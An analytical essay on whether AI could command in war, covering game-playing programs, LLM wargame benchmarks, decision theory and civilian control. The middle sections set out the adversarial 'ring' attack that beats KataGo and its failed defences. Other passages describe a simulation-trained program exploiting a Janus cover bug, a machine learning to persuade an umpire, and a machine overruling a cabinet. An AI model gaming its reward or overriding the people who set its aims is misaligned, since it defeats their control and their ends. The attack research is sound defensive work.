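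Go has far more legal moves per turn than chess, and nobody could write a good formula for who is ahead. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016, learned its judgement from human games and then from games against itself. One network suggested promising moves and another estimated the chance of winning. A tree search combined them. In a common version of this method, the program explores a position *s* by trying next the move *a* with the highest value of

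$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here *Q* is the average result the search has found so far after that move, *P* is the probability the network gave the move before searching it, and *c* is a constant that sets how much the program explores. *N*(*s*) is the number of times the search has visited the position, and *N*(*s*, *a*) is the number of times it has tried the move. The program chooses which moves to examine mainly by *P* at first, then mainly by *Q* as visits accumulate.

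Both programs had three advantages:

- **Fixed rules.** They knew exactly which positions each move could lead to.
- **A defined win.** Nobody could dispute the result of a finished game.
- **Unlimited replays.** AlphaGo could play itself millions of times, and Deep Blue could try a line of play in its search and take it back at no cost.

They could also see the whole board.

### Games closer to war

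| | Fixed rules | Defined win | Unlimited replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| StarCraft II | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diplomacy | For moves, but not for talk | Yes | Against copies, but not against people |
| Military wargames | Partly, since umpires may overrule them | The designers choose one | Only if a computer runs everything |
| War | No | Governments choose one and may change it | No |

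In StarCraft II, a computer game in which players build armies and fight in real time, players can't see enemy forces until they scout them. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top rank of human players in 2019. It learned first from human games and then by playing in a league of programs, some of which were trained only to find weaknesses in the others. Programs have also beaten professionals at poker, where bluffing matters. Hidden information and deception therefore don't prevent a machine from winning, provided that the rules are fixed, winning is clearly defined and the game can be played repeatedly.

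Diplomacy, a board game about the European powers before the First World War, adds negotiation. Players make promises in private, which they may break when everyone reveals their orders at once. Meta's Cicero, announced in 2022, combined a language model that wrote the messages with a planning program that predicted what the other players would do. It finished in the top tenth of those who played more than one game in an online league. Cicero needed records of people playing and talking as well as practice against copies of itself, because copies share habits that human allies do not. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes later work that put off-the-shelf language models, without specialist training, into Diplomacy and re-enactments of the world wars.

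Military wargames have fewer of the features that made chess and Go easy for computers. In *WGSR-Bench*, Yin, Xu and colleagues (2025) built tests for language models from MiaoSuan, a Chinese wargaming platform with more than 400,000 recorded games. They also had a model from the company Zhipu play 16 scenarios against the platform's demonstration opponents. The model chose the objectives, and hand-written rules turned them into plans.

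The model's average win rate ranged from 5% in the worst scenario to 65% in the best two. Averaged across the scenarios, it won about 19% of its games against the red opponent and 63% against the blue one. In one scenario it lost every game against red and won every game against blue. The side it was playing may explain much of this gap, because wargame scenarios often give the two sides different forces. Either way, a commander could have learned very little from a single overall win rate about how the model would do in the next scenario.

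Yin and colleagues also compared models with about 150 people. Elite players scored 92.3 out of 100 for their plans, experts 80.7, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 60.0 and ordinary participants 45.0. Another language model marked the plans. When a question stated that an opponent liked taking risks, all three groups of people picked his likely next move at least 80% of the time, while none of the three models tested got above about 35%. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are weak evidence about models from late 2026.

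*Age of LLM* (2026) pits newer models against each other in a strategy game with hidden information. Of 54 completed matches, 46 ended in a nuclear victory, four in military conquest, three in an ultimatum and one in peace. Conquest took 12.3 turns on average and nuclear victory 18.9, which *Age of LLM* takes as a sign that the models tried conquest too rarely. Four matches are weak evidence for that, and the quick wins may have come against poor play. The rules also changed over seven versions of the game, and in the 36 matches under the later rules, the share of nuclear victories fell to 78%.

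The game counts a victory won with nuclear weapons as a victory, whereas a government would also consider what survived. Simpler measures of success have the same fault. *WARBENCH* (2026), a test of military decision-making, warns that a system rewarded for enemy casualties or captured ground may repeat the mistakes of attrition. American commanders in Vietnam used body counts to measure success, and a machine given the same measure would pursue it more efficiently.

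In many professional wargames, an umpire decides what each move achieves. The Prussian army's wargames of the 1820s used tables and dice, but by the 1870s many umpires had turned to their own judgement because the rules were too slow. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) measured how much an AI umpire's rulings vary when it judges the same actions again. The test used 378 player actions from nine scripted games and kept the dice rolls fixed. The second run changed 3–6% of the outcomes when the AI could only adjust a difficulty set by the rulebook, and 14–16% when the AI set the difficulty itself.

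Epstein's exercise was about a computer break-in rather than a battle, and it does not show which rulings were right. But it suggests that a machine trained on umpired wargames would learn to persuade the umpire as well as to win a war.

### The attacks on superhuman Go programs

Hunter and Bowen cite February 2023 news reports that a person had beaten a top Go program. The player, Kellin Pelrine, was one of the researchers behind a project that had trained a machine to find the program's weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) describe the attack in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. Their target was KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned by playing itself and searches much as AlphaGo did.

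The researchers froze a copy of KataGo and trained an attacking program solely on games against it. The attacker had access to KataGo's output for any position, but not to its parameters. It first learned to trick KataGo into ending the game early by passing while behind on points. The attacker won 99.9% of games this way against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule to stop KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

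They then trained a new attacker against the repaired program, and it exposed a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring. KataGo misjudged the danger to such rings. It typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the threat only one move before the capture.

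With 4,096 search visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than any human player, but the attacker won 97% of games against it at that setting. At ten million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Yet the attacker lost to amateurs. Pelrine learned its method from its game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

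Self-play helps to explain the blind spot. KataGo's search uses its own network to predict the opponent's moves, so it prepares for an opponent who plays as it does. Military staffs also make this mistake. But a person whose opponent plays badly everywhere except around one ring of stones might ask what the opponent wants with the ring, which is a small piece of abduction, while KataGo's search only estimates who is winning.

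### Whether the defences held

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* KataGo's developers had added games that began from ring positions to its training. The researchers put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds in which it learned to resist an attacker and the attacker then learned to beat it again. They also trained a program with a different type of network, in case the old design caused the weakness. They trained new attackers against each defence. The 27% in the second row comes from *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary from the same research institute.

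| Defence | New attacker's win rate | Defender's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| The same program, searching longer | 27% | 65,536 |
| More such training, May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| Different type of network | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences made attacks harder but did not stop them. The KataGo versions trained on ring positions never lost to the original attacker, but a slightly different ring beat them. One new attacker used no rings. It got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits. People can teach a novice to avoid the ring in all its variations, but the programs did not generalise from one ring to the next.

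Tseng and colleagues think other methods may do better, such as training against a varied population of opponents or updating the program while it is under attack. Searching for weaknesses is also getting easier. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents a search method that needs no training and does not depend on how the target works. Both attackers and defenders can use it.

### An enemy who looks for weaknesses

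For a commander, the Go results mean that a machine's record against ordinary opponents does not show how it will do against one who has studied it. An enemy who captures a copy, or buys the commercial model it came from, can practise against it in private, as the researchers did, until an attack works. An enemy without the right copy may still have a chance. Without further training, the attacker trained against KataGo won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, another superhuman program, and people have since used the ring attack on several others.

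Following the machine only when it reported a 99% chance of winning would not reliably protect a commander, because KataGo reported that level of confidence in most of these defeats.

Human generals have weaknesses too, and the Allies exploited those of the German command before the 1944 landings. But the Allies could not repeatedly test deceptions on a copy of a German commander. An enemy could do this with a machine that stays the same from day to day, and if the machine runs in many headquarters, one successful trick could work in all of them. Armies can reduce the risk by keeping the system secret, changing it often and using several different ones. They can also have officers watch for moves that look stupid. The officers can do this even if they are weaker than the machine, since amateurs easily beat the attacking program that beat KataGo.

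KataGo is one program for one game, and a language model would have different weaknesses. But something similar happened in simulated air combat. In August 2020 a program beat a human F-16 pilot in dogfights. Hunter and Bowen report that Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay doubted this proved much, because a simpler threat had fooled the program after it adapted to complicated ones.

### The undecidability argument

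Hunter and Bowen also argue from mathematics. The "biggest hurdle" they identify for AI is undecidability, which means that no procedure can answer every case of a problem correctly. Their example is the card game *Magic: The Gathering*.

The standard example is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop. Suppose a program *H* always gave the right answer. A programmer could then write a program *D* that runs *H* on *D* itself, then runs forever if *H* predicts that *D* will stop, and stops if *H* predicts that *D* will run forever. *H* is wrong about *D* either way, so no such *H* can exist.

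Churchill, Biderman and Herrick proved in *Magic* (2019) that perfect play in the card game Magic: The Gathering is at least as hard as the halting problem, the problem of determining whether any given program will eventually stop. Thomas Bläsius's lecture slides outline the proof. The players reach a position in which the cards force every remaining move, and those moves carry out the steps of a computer that can run any program. The first player wins if and only if the program stops. No general procedure can solve the halting problem, so none can always tell who will win, even though neither player has a choice left to make.

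The theorem is sound, but it does not show a limit specific to AI. No human player can work out the winner of every *Magic* position either, unless human minds can do something that no computation can, which nobody has shown. People still play *Magic* well because they need only a better move than their opponent's in the positions that arise. The Next Web (2019) also points out that some games of *Magic* have outcomes that can be computed.

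Programs play Go far better than people do, though they haven't solved it. The game is decidable, since a big enough computer could in principle work out perfect play, but it has about 10¹⁷² possible positions and no computer will ever come close to doing so.

Applying the theorem to war is even harder. The proof requires exact rules and room for a calculation of any length. Armies have limited tanks and time, so even with exact rules war would be more like Go, which is impossible to solve in practice but not undecidable. If war has no exact rules, the theorem does not apply to it, but the absence of rules is itself a much better objection to machine command than the theorem.

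Undecidability does count against the hope that a powerful enough machine could always find the winning plan and prove that it wins. Go already gave good reason to doubt that. A commander who uses a machine will get plans that aren't guaranteed to work, as he does from his staff.

### Few wars and many simulations

Replays are the hardest of the missing advantages to replace. MiaoSuan has more than 500 recorded games for every real battle in Christopher Lawrence's database. The real battles also differ in weapons, ground and purpose, and the surviving evidence comes largely from people who were there. In a talk recorded in *73 Easting* (Orlansky and Thorpe, 1992), General Larry Welch, a former US Air Force chief of staff, said that most histories of battles are glimpses of the truth joined together, with the gaps filled as well as possible.

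Drones and radios now record much more of a battle than anyone could in earlier wars. This helps more with tactics than with strategy, because a war that produces a million hours of video still has only one outcome to learn from. Armies and developers therefore turn to simulation. The simulation of the Battle of 73 Easting shows what can be preserved of a real battle.

On 26 February 1991, in a sandstorm in Iraq, three troops (company-sized units) of an American cavalry regiment destroyed a brigade of the Republican Guard. Researchers later walked the battlefield, interviewed the soldiers, studied the radio traffic and rebuilt the battle on a network of simulators. According to the conference record, nobody had ever recorded a battle in greater detail, and the Americans were outnumbered three to one. A count of armoured fighting vehicles, however, gives 91 Iraqi against 65 American. The two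 figures may measure different things, but anyone training a machine on the battle would need to know which to use.

The vehicle count comes from *73 Easting Battle Replication* (Christenson and Zirkle, 1992), which reran the battle in Janus, a US Army combat simulation. Christenson and Zirkle knew the vehicles' positions to within a metre and which way many of the Iraqi tanks were facing. They did not know how many of those tanks had already been destroyed by aircraft or had no crew, so they treated all of them as ready to fight. They had to guess the Iraqi infantry's weapons, and they simulated 147 soldiers where another team used 310. They left out the Iraqi counterattacks because they lacked reliable data.

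The simulated losses of armoured vehicles were nevertheless close to the real ones at the first attempt, which surprised Christenson and Zirkle. But the simulated American tanks fired 477 rounds, while the real ones fired 125, partly because the simulation gave them weaker ammunition and partly because they shot at empty earthworks, which other reconstructions left out. Some of the errors may have cancelled out, since the extra Iraqi crews would make the Americans' task harder than it was, and leaving out the counterattacks would make it easier. A simulation can therefore match the outcome of a battle without reproducing how it happened.

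The reconstruction also left out command decisions, because the American vehicles followed the routes that the real ones had taken. Christenson and Zirkle then varied the weather, the Iraqi gun sights and the direction the Iraqi vehicles faced, but kept both sides' tactics the same. Real Iraqi commanders with better sights or a clear view might have fought differently.

Hunter and Bowen cite research in which generative models got worse when they trained repeatedly on their own output. Go programs also train on their own games, but they improve because the rules of Go correctly determine who won each game. A war simulation determines the winner using its designers' assumptions, including their mistaken ones. In the Janus simulation, for example, a vehicle that moved only ten metres at a time was always treated as under cover, even in open desert. A program rewarded for winning in Janus could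 well learn to exploit this error by moving vehicles across open desert ten metres at a time.

Soldiers also train in simulations, and Christenson and Zirkle credit such exercises with much of the regiment's confidence. But a tank crew already knows that open desert offers no cover. A language model may also have learned this from writing about tanks, while a program trained only in the simulator cannot learn it before the battle.

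## Choosing the ends: prediction and judgement

Chess, Go and simulated dogfights come with a definition of winning, but in war a government has to decide what would count as winning and how much to sacrifice for it. In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), Avi Goldfarb, who studies the economics of AI, and Jon Lindsay, a scholar of international security, argue that this is one reason armies will still need people. They expanded the argument in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), an article in the journal *International Security*. Their argument does not depend on whether machines can reason abductively, so it could hold even if Hunter and Bowen are wrong about that.

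### Four parts of a decision

Goldfarb and Lindsay divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Data are the incoming information, such as patrol reports and satellite images. Prediction fills in missing information about the present (whether a shape in a photograph is a tank) as well as the future. Judgement settles how much each possible outcome is worth, and action carries out the choice.

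They use "judgment" to mean the choice of ends, which is much narrower than command judgement. Much of what people admire in great commanders, including coup d'œil, would count as prediction in this scheme. Hunter and Bowen instead use the word to mean knowing which kind of inference to apply.

The rest of the argument is economic. When bread gets cheaper, people buy more of it and want more butter. Machine learning makes predictions easier to produce, so organisations will make more of them. But a prediction is of little use until somebody has decided what is at stake, so good data and clear aims become more valuable. Both are often lacking in war, because reports are unreliable and people disagree about what they are fighting for.

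Goldfarb and Lindsay see a precedent in earlier waves of automation. Engines and long-range weapons took over much of the action, and sensors and networks took over much of the data collection. Headquarters still grew larger and needed better-educated staff, because people had to interpret the new information and coordinate the response.

Unlike Hunter and Bowen, they expect better data to make a large difference. They think computers with enough relevant, untampered data may pursue a given aim better than people do.

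### One forecast, two orders

Decision theory has a standard rule for combining forecasts with values:

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\sum_s P(s\mid e)\,V(a,s)$$

Here *a* is an action, *s* is a possible state of the world and *e* is the evidence. For each action, the commander multiplies its value in each state, *V*, by the probability of that state, *P*, and adds up the results. The best action, *a*\*, is the one with the highest total. Machine learning can supply the probabilities, but someone must supply the values. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, uses the example of a weather forecast. The forecast gives the chance of rain, but whether to take an umbrella also depends on how much you mind getting wet or carrying the umbrella.

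Suppose a garrison holds a border town, and a machine estimates a 40% chance of an enemy attack this week. If the garrison stays and the enemy attacks, both the town and the garrison are lost. If the garrison stays and the enemy doesn't attack, both are safe. Withdrawing saves the garrison but gives up the town.

Two governments might value these outcomes differently. Both give 100 to keeping everything and 0 to losing everything. The first is about to open peace talks and wants the town to bargain with, so it gives withdrawal only 40. The second has no other trained troops, so it gives withdrawal 80.

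| Action | Value if the enemy attacks (0.4) | Value if he does not (0.6) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold, either government | 0 | 100 | 60 |
| Withdraw, first government | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Withdraw, second government | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The first government should order the garrison to hold and the second should order it to withdraw, although both have the same forecast and rank the three outcomes in the same order. They differ only in how bad they think it would be to give up the town.

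The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb model decisions in this form, with a safe action worth *S* and a risky one worth *R* if things go well and *r* if they go badly. If *p* is the probability that things go well, the risky action is better when

$$pR+(1-p)r>S,\qquad\text{that is, when}\quad p>\frac{S-r}{R-r}$$

The first government should therefore hold the town whenever the chance of no attack is above 40%, and the second only when it is above 80%. They give opposite orders only when the chance is between those figures. With a perfect forecast, which would put the chance at either 0% or 100%, they would always make the same decision.

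The comparison with bread and butter does not always hold, because a better forecast can make it less important to get the values exactly right. In *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (2019), the same three economists find that prediction and judgment are complements only as long as judgment is not too difficult. They add that in complex situations the effect of better prediction depends a great deal on whether it makes automated decisions possible.

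But even a perfect forecast cannot settle a disagreement about which outcome is better. A third government might believe that giving up the town without a fight would drive away its allies. If it scores losing the garrison in battle at 50 and withdrawing at 40, it should hold the town even when it knows the attack is coming.

Soon after the Ardennes attack, Eisenhower planned to pull back from Strasbourg to shorten his line. Charles de Gaulle, who led the French government, regarded the loss of the city as a national disaster and told French troops to defend it regardless. In early January 1945 Eisenhower changed his plan. He could not have learned how much Strasbourg was worth to the alliance from a better estimate of German strength.

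The formula assumes that the enemy will not respond to what the commander does, but the enemy might attack because the garrison has stayed. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a version that allows for such responses by making the probability of each outcome depend on the action. Both versions, like the staff's table of hypotheses, cover only the possibilities that somebody has thought to list.

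### Where machines have the advantage

Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI's usefulness to vary with the available data and how hard it is to choose the ends. Combining these two factors gives four cases, and they provide a military example of each.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear ends** | Machines have the advantage: logistics and administration | Automation is risky: targeting |
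| **Difficult ends** | People and machines work together: intelligence and planning | People have the advantage: strategy and command |

Logistics resembles the commercial work that AI already does well. A Georgia Tech article about the research gives the example of the mining company Rio Tinto, whose self-driving trucks carry material along mapped, predictable routes. Nobody has to reconsider a trip's purpose unless something blocks the road.

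Targeting is dangerous because a machine can have clear instructions but poor information, so it may fire on civilians or friendly troops while doing what its designers told it to do. In intelligence and planning, sensors produce more data than people can read. Machines can help sort it, but people have to notice when the mission has changed and the data are no longer relevant. Strategy and command are harder than either because they involve little reliable data and aims that are hard to settle.

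A task can move from one box of the table to another as circumstances change. Delivering fuel is usually ordinary logistics, but when a besieged city has enough for its hospital or its garrison and not both, someone has to choose between them. The data may be as good as before, but no supply manual covers that choice. The table is therefore more useful for assessing a task on a particular day than for deciding which branches of an army to automate.

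Lindsay supports this sorting with eight conditions under which machine learning works best, published by Erik Brynjolfsson and Tom Mitchell in 2017. They include clear feedback, a problem that does not change quickly, and no need for long chains of reasoning that rely on background knowledge or common sense. He finds that war complicates all eight, although it seems to meet one, tolerance for error, more easily than the rest. The condition about reasoning has become dated, because language models now reason at length and draw on wide background knowledge. The conditions about clear feedback and stable problems are less dated, because they describe the task, and progress in AI does not make a war's aims any clearer.

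### Why an enemy would attack data and aims

Goldfarb and Lindsay reason that if an army's strength comes to depend on good data and clear aims, its enemies will attack both. Enemies can attack the data by planting false information or using tactics that do not appear in the system's training data. The computer scientist David Parnas raised a similar problem in 1985, after resigning from an advisory panel on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American programme to shoot down ballistic missiles. Lindsay quotes his warning that the software had to rely on assumptions about enemy weapons, some of which the enemy could change on the day of battle.

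An enemy can attack the choice of ends by spreading disinformation, exploiting divisions within an alliance, or creating situations in which any decision will be controversial. Suppose an army lets a machine fire on rocket launchers in open country, and the enemy moves its launchers next to a school. The machine may identify every launcher correctly, but the army has not decided whether to fire there. Allies may disagree, and the launchers can keep firing while they argue.

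For this reason Goldfarb and Lindsay think that AI could make wars longer and less decisive, whereas many commentators expect it to make them faster. Lindsay adds that war tests how much each side is willing to suffer. An opponent learns very little about that from fighting an army of robots, so it may try to find out by attacking civilians, spreading the war to other regions or prolonging it. He sees some evidence of this in American drone campaigns.

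These incentives are real but predate machine learning. Goldfarb and Lindsay acknowledge that enemies have always tried to undermine political will, and a launcher beside a school would also trouble a human artillery officer. Machines add the risk that an old instruction will be applied to a case the people who wrote it never considered, and that this will happen many times before anyone notices. Any estimate of how much longer wars would last as a result is a guess.

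### Whether a machine can choose the ends

Goldfarb and Lindsay argued that machines do not understand why their predictions matter. They wrote before ChatGPT's release, when giving a machine an aim usually meant giving it a number to maximise. Lindsay restated the argument in 2023, after the release, and classed generative AI as another form of statistical prediction that leaves values to people.

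A staff can now state its aims to a language model in ordinary prose, such as keeping the town if possible, preserving the garrison as the country's last trained force, and avoiding anything that would wreck next month's talks. The model can weigh these aims against the forecast, recommend an order and explain the trade-off. It can also deal with cases that nobody listed, which is a considerable advantage because just twenty yes-or-no facts produce more than a million possible situations, and no government will write down a value for each.

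The comparison with butter doesn't rule this out. When butter becomes more valuable, people have more reason to look for a substitute, and margarine came out of a competition Napoleon III held to find one. Likewise, if choosing ends becomes the more valuable part of a decision, developers have more reason to automate it.

One way to automate the choice of ends is to treat people's values as something to predict. An aide who has worked for a president for ten years can often tell which option she will choose, and a model trained on records of her past decisions might learn to do this too. Agrawal and colleagues end their paper by conjecturing what will happen when AI learns to predict human judgement. In the article from Georgia Tech, Lindsay wondered when people would automate judgement and whether parts of it would be hard to automate.

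It is uncertain how well current models apply stated aims in war. In the Chinese wargaming tests, language models were much worse than people at predicting an opponent's next move, even when told the opponent's appetite for risk. But those models are now well over a year old, and predicting an opponent is not quite the same task as applying a government's aims. It would be unwise to base a case for human command on the assumption that this weakness will last.

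A more lasting difficulty is that the aims may change. In the Korean War, the United States and its allies first set out to drive the North Korean army back across the 38th parallel. After their victories in September 1950 they tried to unify the country, and after China intervened they eventually accepted a ceasefire near the old line. A machine that had correctly learned the October aim of unification would have given the wrong orders the following spring. Its owners could have updated its instructions, but they would first have had to decide what they now wanted.

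Governments are also divided. Lindsay points out that political factions disagree about war aims and about the terms on which to negotiate. Knowing what every minister wants may not reveal what the government wants. Suppose three ministers must choose between holding the town, withdrawing and offering talks:

- The first prefers holding, then withdrawing, then talks.
- The second prefers withdrawing, then talks, then holding.
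- The third prefers talks, then holding, then withdrawing.

Two of the three ministers prefer holding to withdrawing, two prefer withdrawing to talks, and two prefer talks to holding. Whichever option the government picks, a majority would rather have another. The French mathematician Condorcet described this kind of cycle in the eighteenth century. Even if a machine predicted each minister's vote perfectly, there would be no majority view for it to carry out. The government needs a procedure for ending the argument, such as letting the prime minister decide, and choosing that procedure is itself a political decision.

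### Standing to decide

A better machine could refute the claim that machines cannot choose ends well, but not the claim that they have no standing to choose them, which is about authority rather than ability. A pollster who can predict an election to within a tenth of a percentage point still cannot appoint the winner, and if the forecast differs from the count, the forecast was wrong. Likewise, if a machine predicts that the cabinet will want to hold the town and the cabinet decides to withdraw, the prediction was wrong about the government's aims, however good the reasoning behind it.

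The machine's assessment that withdrawal is a mistake might still be correct. A cabinet can choose foolishly, and good advice might change its mind. But a correct assessment would not give the machine the authority to overrule the cabinet, just as it would not give a general that authority.

General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the United Nations forces in Korea, publicly pressed for a wider war after his government had decided to limit it. President Harry Truman dismissed him in April 1951. Truman had the right to decide what the United States was fighting for without proving that he was the better strategist. The political scientist Eliot Cohen calls this relationship between civilian leaders and generals an "unequal dialogue", in which both sides argue but the civilians have the last word.

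MacArthur's dismissal also shows why the argument from standing is a weaker case for human commanders than it seems. By that argument, only governments may set the aims of war, and generals already work towards aims that others have set. If a government can delegate the choice of a course of action to a general, a machine's lack of standing does not alone rule out delegating that choice to the machine.

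Unlike a machine, a general can answer for the result of a decision. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) describes accountability as a moral and legal condition that assigns responsibility to a human being, who must answer for the consequences. It also points out that AI can often keep a more objective record of the information behind a decision than people can, since fear, memory and time pressure have always obscured their reasoning. Such a record would help an inquiry, but the inquiry would still need a person to hold responsible. A government could meet this requirement by naming an officer to answer for the machine's orders, though that would be unfair if the officer had no real chance to check them.

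Delegation also brings political choices into technical work. Suppose an engineer sets a targeting system to fire when it is at least 90% sure that a vehicle is a missile launcher and not a civilian lorry. That threshold makes sense only if hitting a lorry is nine times as bad as hitting a launcher is good. A 99% threshold makes sense only if it is ninety-nine times as bad. Whoever picks the threshold decides how much risk to civilians the army will accept, perhaps without any minister knowing that the choice exists.

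Goldfarb and Lindsay expect such choices to multiply and spread through an army that uses AI. Civilians would have to understand the technical settings, and junior soldiers would have to understand the politics. They warn that sharing responsibility among everyone could leave no one responsible. Involving more people would also give more of them a chance to block a decision or bargain over it for their own service's benefit.

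Leaders may also hand over the choice of ends without meaning to. The Australian National University report *AI Automated Systems and Resort to Force Decision Making* (2025) puts the displacement of human judgement first among four complications that AI brings to decisions about going to war. In an economic model by Agrawal and colleagues, people with limited attention may give machines real authority even when human input would lead to better decisions. For example, a minister who approves two hundred recommendations a day has probably not considered what following each one would sacrifice.

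To prevent this, a government could let a machine choose among courses of action but require it to refer back any that affect the aims of the war. Those choices are hard to recognise, since pulling back from Strasbourg began as a way to shorten the line. A current language model planning a similar withdrawal could probably warn that it would anger an ally, but the governments would still have to decide how many soldiers' lives to risk for that ally's sake.

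## The case that machines could outdo human commanders

A government could keep the choice of ends for itself and still hand the rest of a general's work to a machine, if the machine did it better. The optimists' best argument for expecting this is that human judgement in war is much less reliable than soldiers like to believe, so a machine has a lower standard to beat.

### How far earlier optimists went

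In 2016 Kareem Ayoub and Kenneth Payne predicted that AI would soon profoundly affect strategy and upset existing balances of power. They were thinking mostly of narrow systems that would influence human decisions, and treated general AI as a more distant prospect.

Keith Dear, a Royal Air Force officer with a doctorate in psychology, went further in *Artificial Intelligence and Decision-Making* (2019), where he predicted that people would take themselves out of the loop as machines outperformed them in one field after another. A heading in the slides for his 2019 talk *The Science of Information Warfare* reads "Out of the loop & off the team".

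But in *More Science, Less Art*, also from 2019, Dear left commanders in charge and asked them to state the assumptions and evidence behind their decisions. He was attacking appeals to genius, such as T. E. Lawrence's claim that books could teach nine-tenths of tactics, while the irrational tenth, "like the kingfisher flashing across the pool", was the test of generals. Dear answered that a general who does something brilliant and unexpected has either calculated the probabilities differently from the enemy or thought one step further about what the enemy expects, and can write that reasoning down. In a rigid hierarchy, nobody can question a plan that rests on the general's genius without seeming to question the general.

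In a 2021 interview with the Carnegie Council about his book *I, Warbot*, Payne said it was entirely plausible that an autonomous system would run the operational level of war, linking tactical actions together and bringing up reserves. But he expected people to keep a role in strategy for the rest of his lifetime, because strategy depends on what the enemy intends, how hard they will fight and what one's own side wants. For strategy, he favoured teams of people and machines, as in "centaur" chess, where players consult a computer before moving. He thought people would have to step in at some "firebreak", but admitted that it was not clear where, a difficulty that the dispute over Strasbourg illustrates.

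Lieutenant General Michael Groen, then head of the US military's AI centre, told Breaking Defense in 2021 that AI could give commanders the information behind coup d'œil, the ability to grasp a battlefield at a glance, and simulate the consequences of each move. But he said it would not "turn everybody into a Napoleon".

### Three kinds of intuition

Gerras and Hill, two professors at the US Army War College, do not reserve any level of war for people. In *Meat Versus Machines* (2024), they argue that the brain is "made of meat", not magic, and that armed forces should plan their research on the assumption that human intuition has no inherent advantage over AI. They do not say that machines are already better, but they worry that an army that takes human superiority for granted will never build a machine that could disprove it, while a rival will build one.

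Gerras and Hill borrow their definition of intuition from Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI. By this definition, an expert uses intuition when he answers quickly but cannot describe in detail how he reached the answer. People easily believe that this ability has special powers, and Gerras and Hill examine three versions of that belief.

Metaphysical intuition is access to the truth through a spiritual source. Someone who believes that God guides a commander's conscience has reason to doubt that God would guide a computer. Gerras and Hill object that no contest between people and machines could change this believer's mind, so an army cannot use the belief to judge what machines can do. That seems right, but it doesn't address the religious objection to letting machines kill, which does not depend on how well they decide.

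Hill and Gerras distinguish "we should not do it" from "we cannot do it" in their later essay *Beyond Belief* (2024). They add that moral concerns should not limit the development of these weapons, because such concerns have rarely stopped earlier weapons. This is a prediction about governments, and someone can accept it and still think the weapons are wrong.

Gerras and Hill reply that evolutionary intuition, the gut feeling that helped our ancestors survive, often misleads people in modern conditions. They quote the political scientists Eric Oliver and Thomas Wood, who observe that our intuition is that the earth is flat. Intuition may be least reliable when commanders most want it. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman noted that leaders turn to it especially when the facts leave them uncertain, because it makes them feel confident.

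Gerras and Hill argue that people confuse ends with means if they say a machine can never have these instincts because it did not evolve as we did. Deep Blue, for example, beat Kasparov at chess without thinking like him. John McCarthy, another founder of AI, thought that people should judge AI by how well it helps them reach their goals, whether or not it works as they do.

This is a good reply to Hunter and Bowen, but a machine's method still matters for predicting where it will fail, as KataGo's weakness with rings of stones showed.

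### Firefighters and formulas

Defenders of human command have real evidence for the value of expert intuition, which comes from long experience. The psychologist Gary Klein studied firefighters, nurses, pilots and soldiers at work and found that experts recognise a situation as similar to earlier ones, think of an action that worked then, and check whether it suits the present case. They consider another action only if the first does not fit, and rarely compare a list of options.

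In Klein's best-known story, a lieutenant led his crew into a house to put out a kitchen fire. The water had little effect, and the living room was too hot and too quiet for a fire of that size. He ordered everyone out, and moments later the floor they had been standing on collapsed. The main fire was in a basement he did not know existed. The lieutenant credited extrasensory perception, but Klein thought years of fires had taught him what a kitchen fire should feel like. The lieutenant had noticed that his first explanation of the fire was wrong and acted before he had a better one, and a commander faced with dummy tanks needs much the same ability.

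Another psychologist, Paul Meehl, was much less impressed by experts. In 1954 he reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas, and the formulas nearly always did as well or better. In one study that Kahneman describes, fourteen counsellors predicted students' first-year grades after interviewing them and reading their test results and personal statements. A formula that used only school grades and one aptitude test beat eleven of the fourteen. When William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 such comparisons in 2000, formulas did substantially better in at least a third of them, experts did substantially better in at most about a sixth, and the rest were close.

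The formulas were often no more than weighted sums:

$$\hat y=w_1x_1+w_2x_2+\dots+w_kx_k$$

Each *x* is a cue, such as a test score, and each *w* is the weight it receives. Part of the advantage of such a formula is that it always gives the same answer to the same case. Experts often change their minds when they see the same information again. If a perfectly steady expert's forecasts would have a correlation of *r* with the outcomes, random variation in the expert's judgement lowers it to

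$$r'=r\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_n^2}}$$

Here *σₛ*² is how much the steady forecasts vary from case to case, and *σₙ*² is the random variation. If the two are equal, a correlation of 0.6 falls to 0.42. An expert may therefore know exactly which cues matter and still forecast less accurately than a formula based on the same knowledge.

Kahneman reconciled Klein's findings with Meehl's by setting three conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to learn from, the expert must have practised in it repeatedly, and feedback must be quick and clear. Firefighters meet these conditions because they attend many house fires, which are governed by the same physics, and find out within minutes whether a decision worked.

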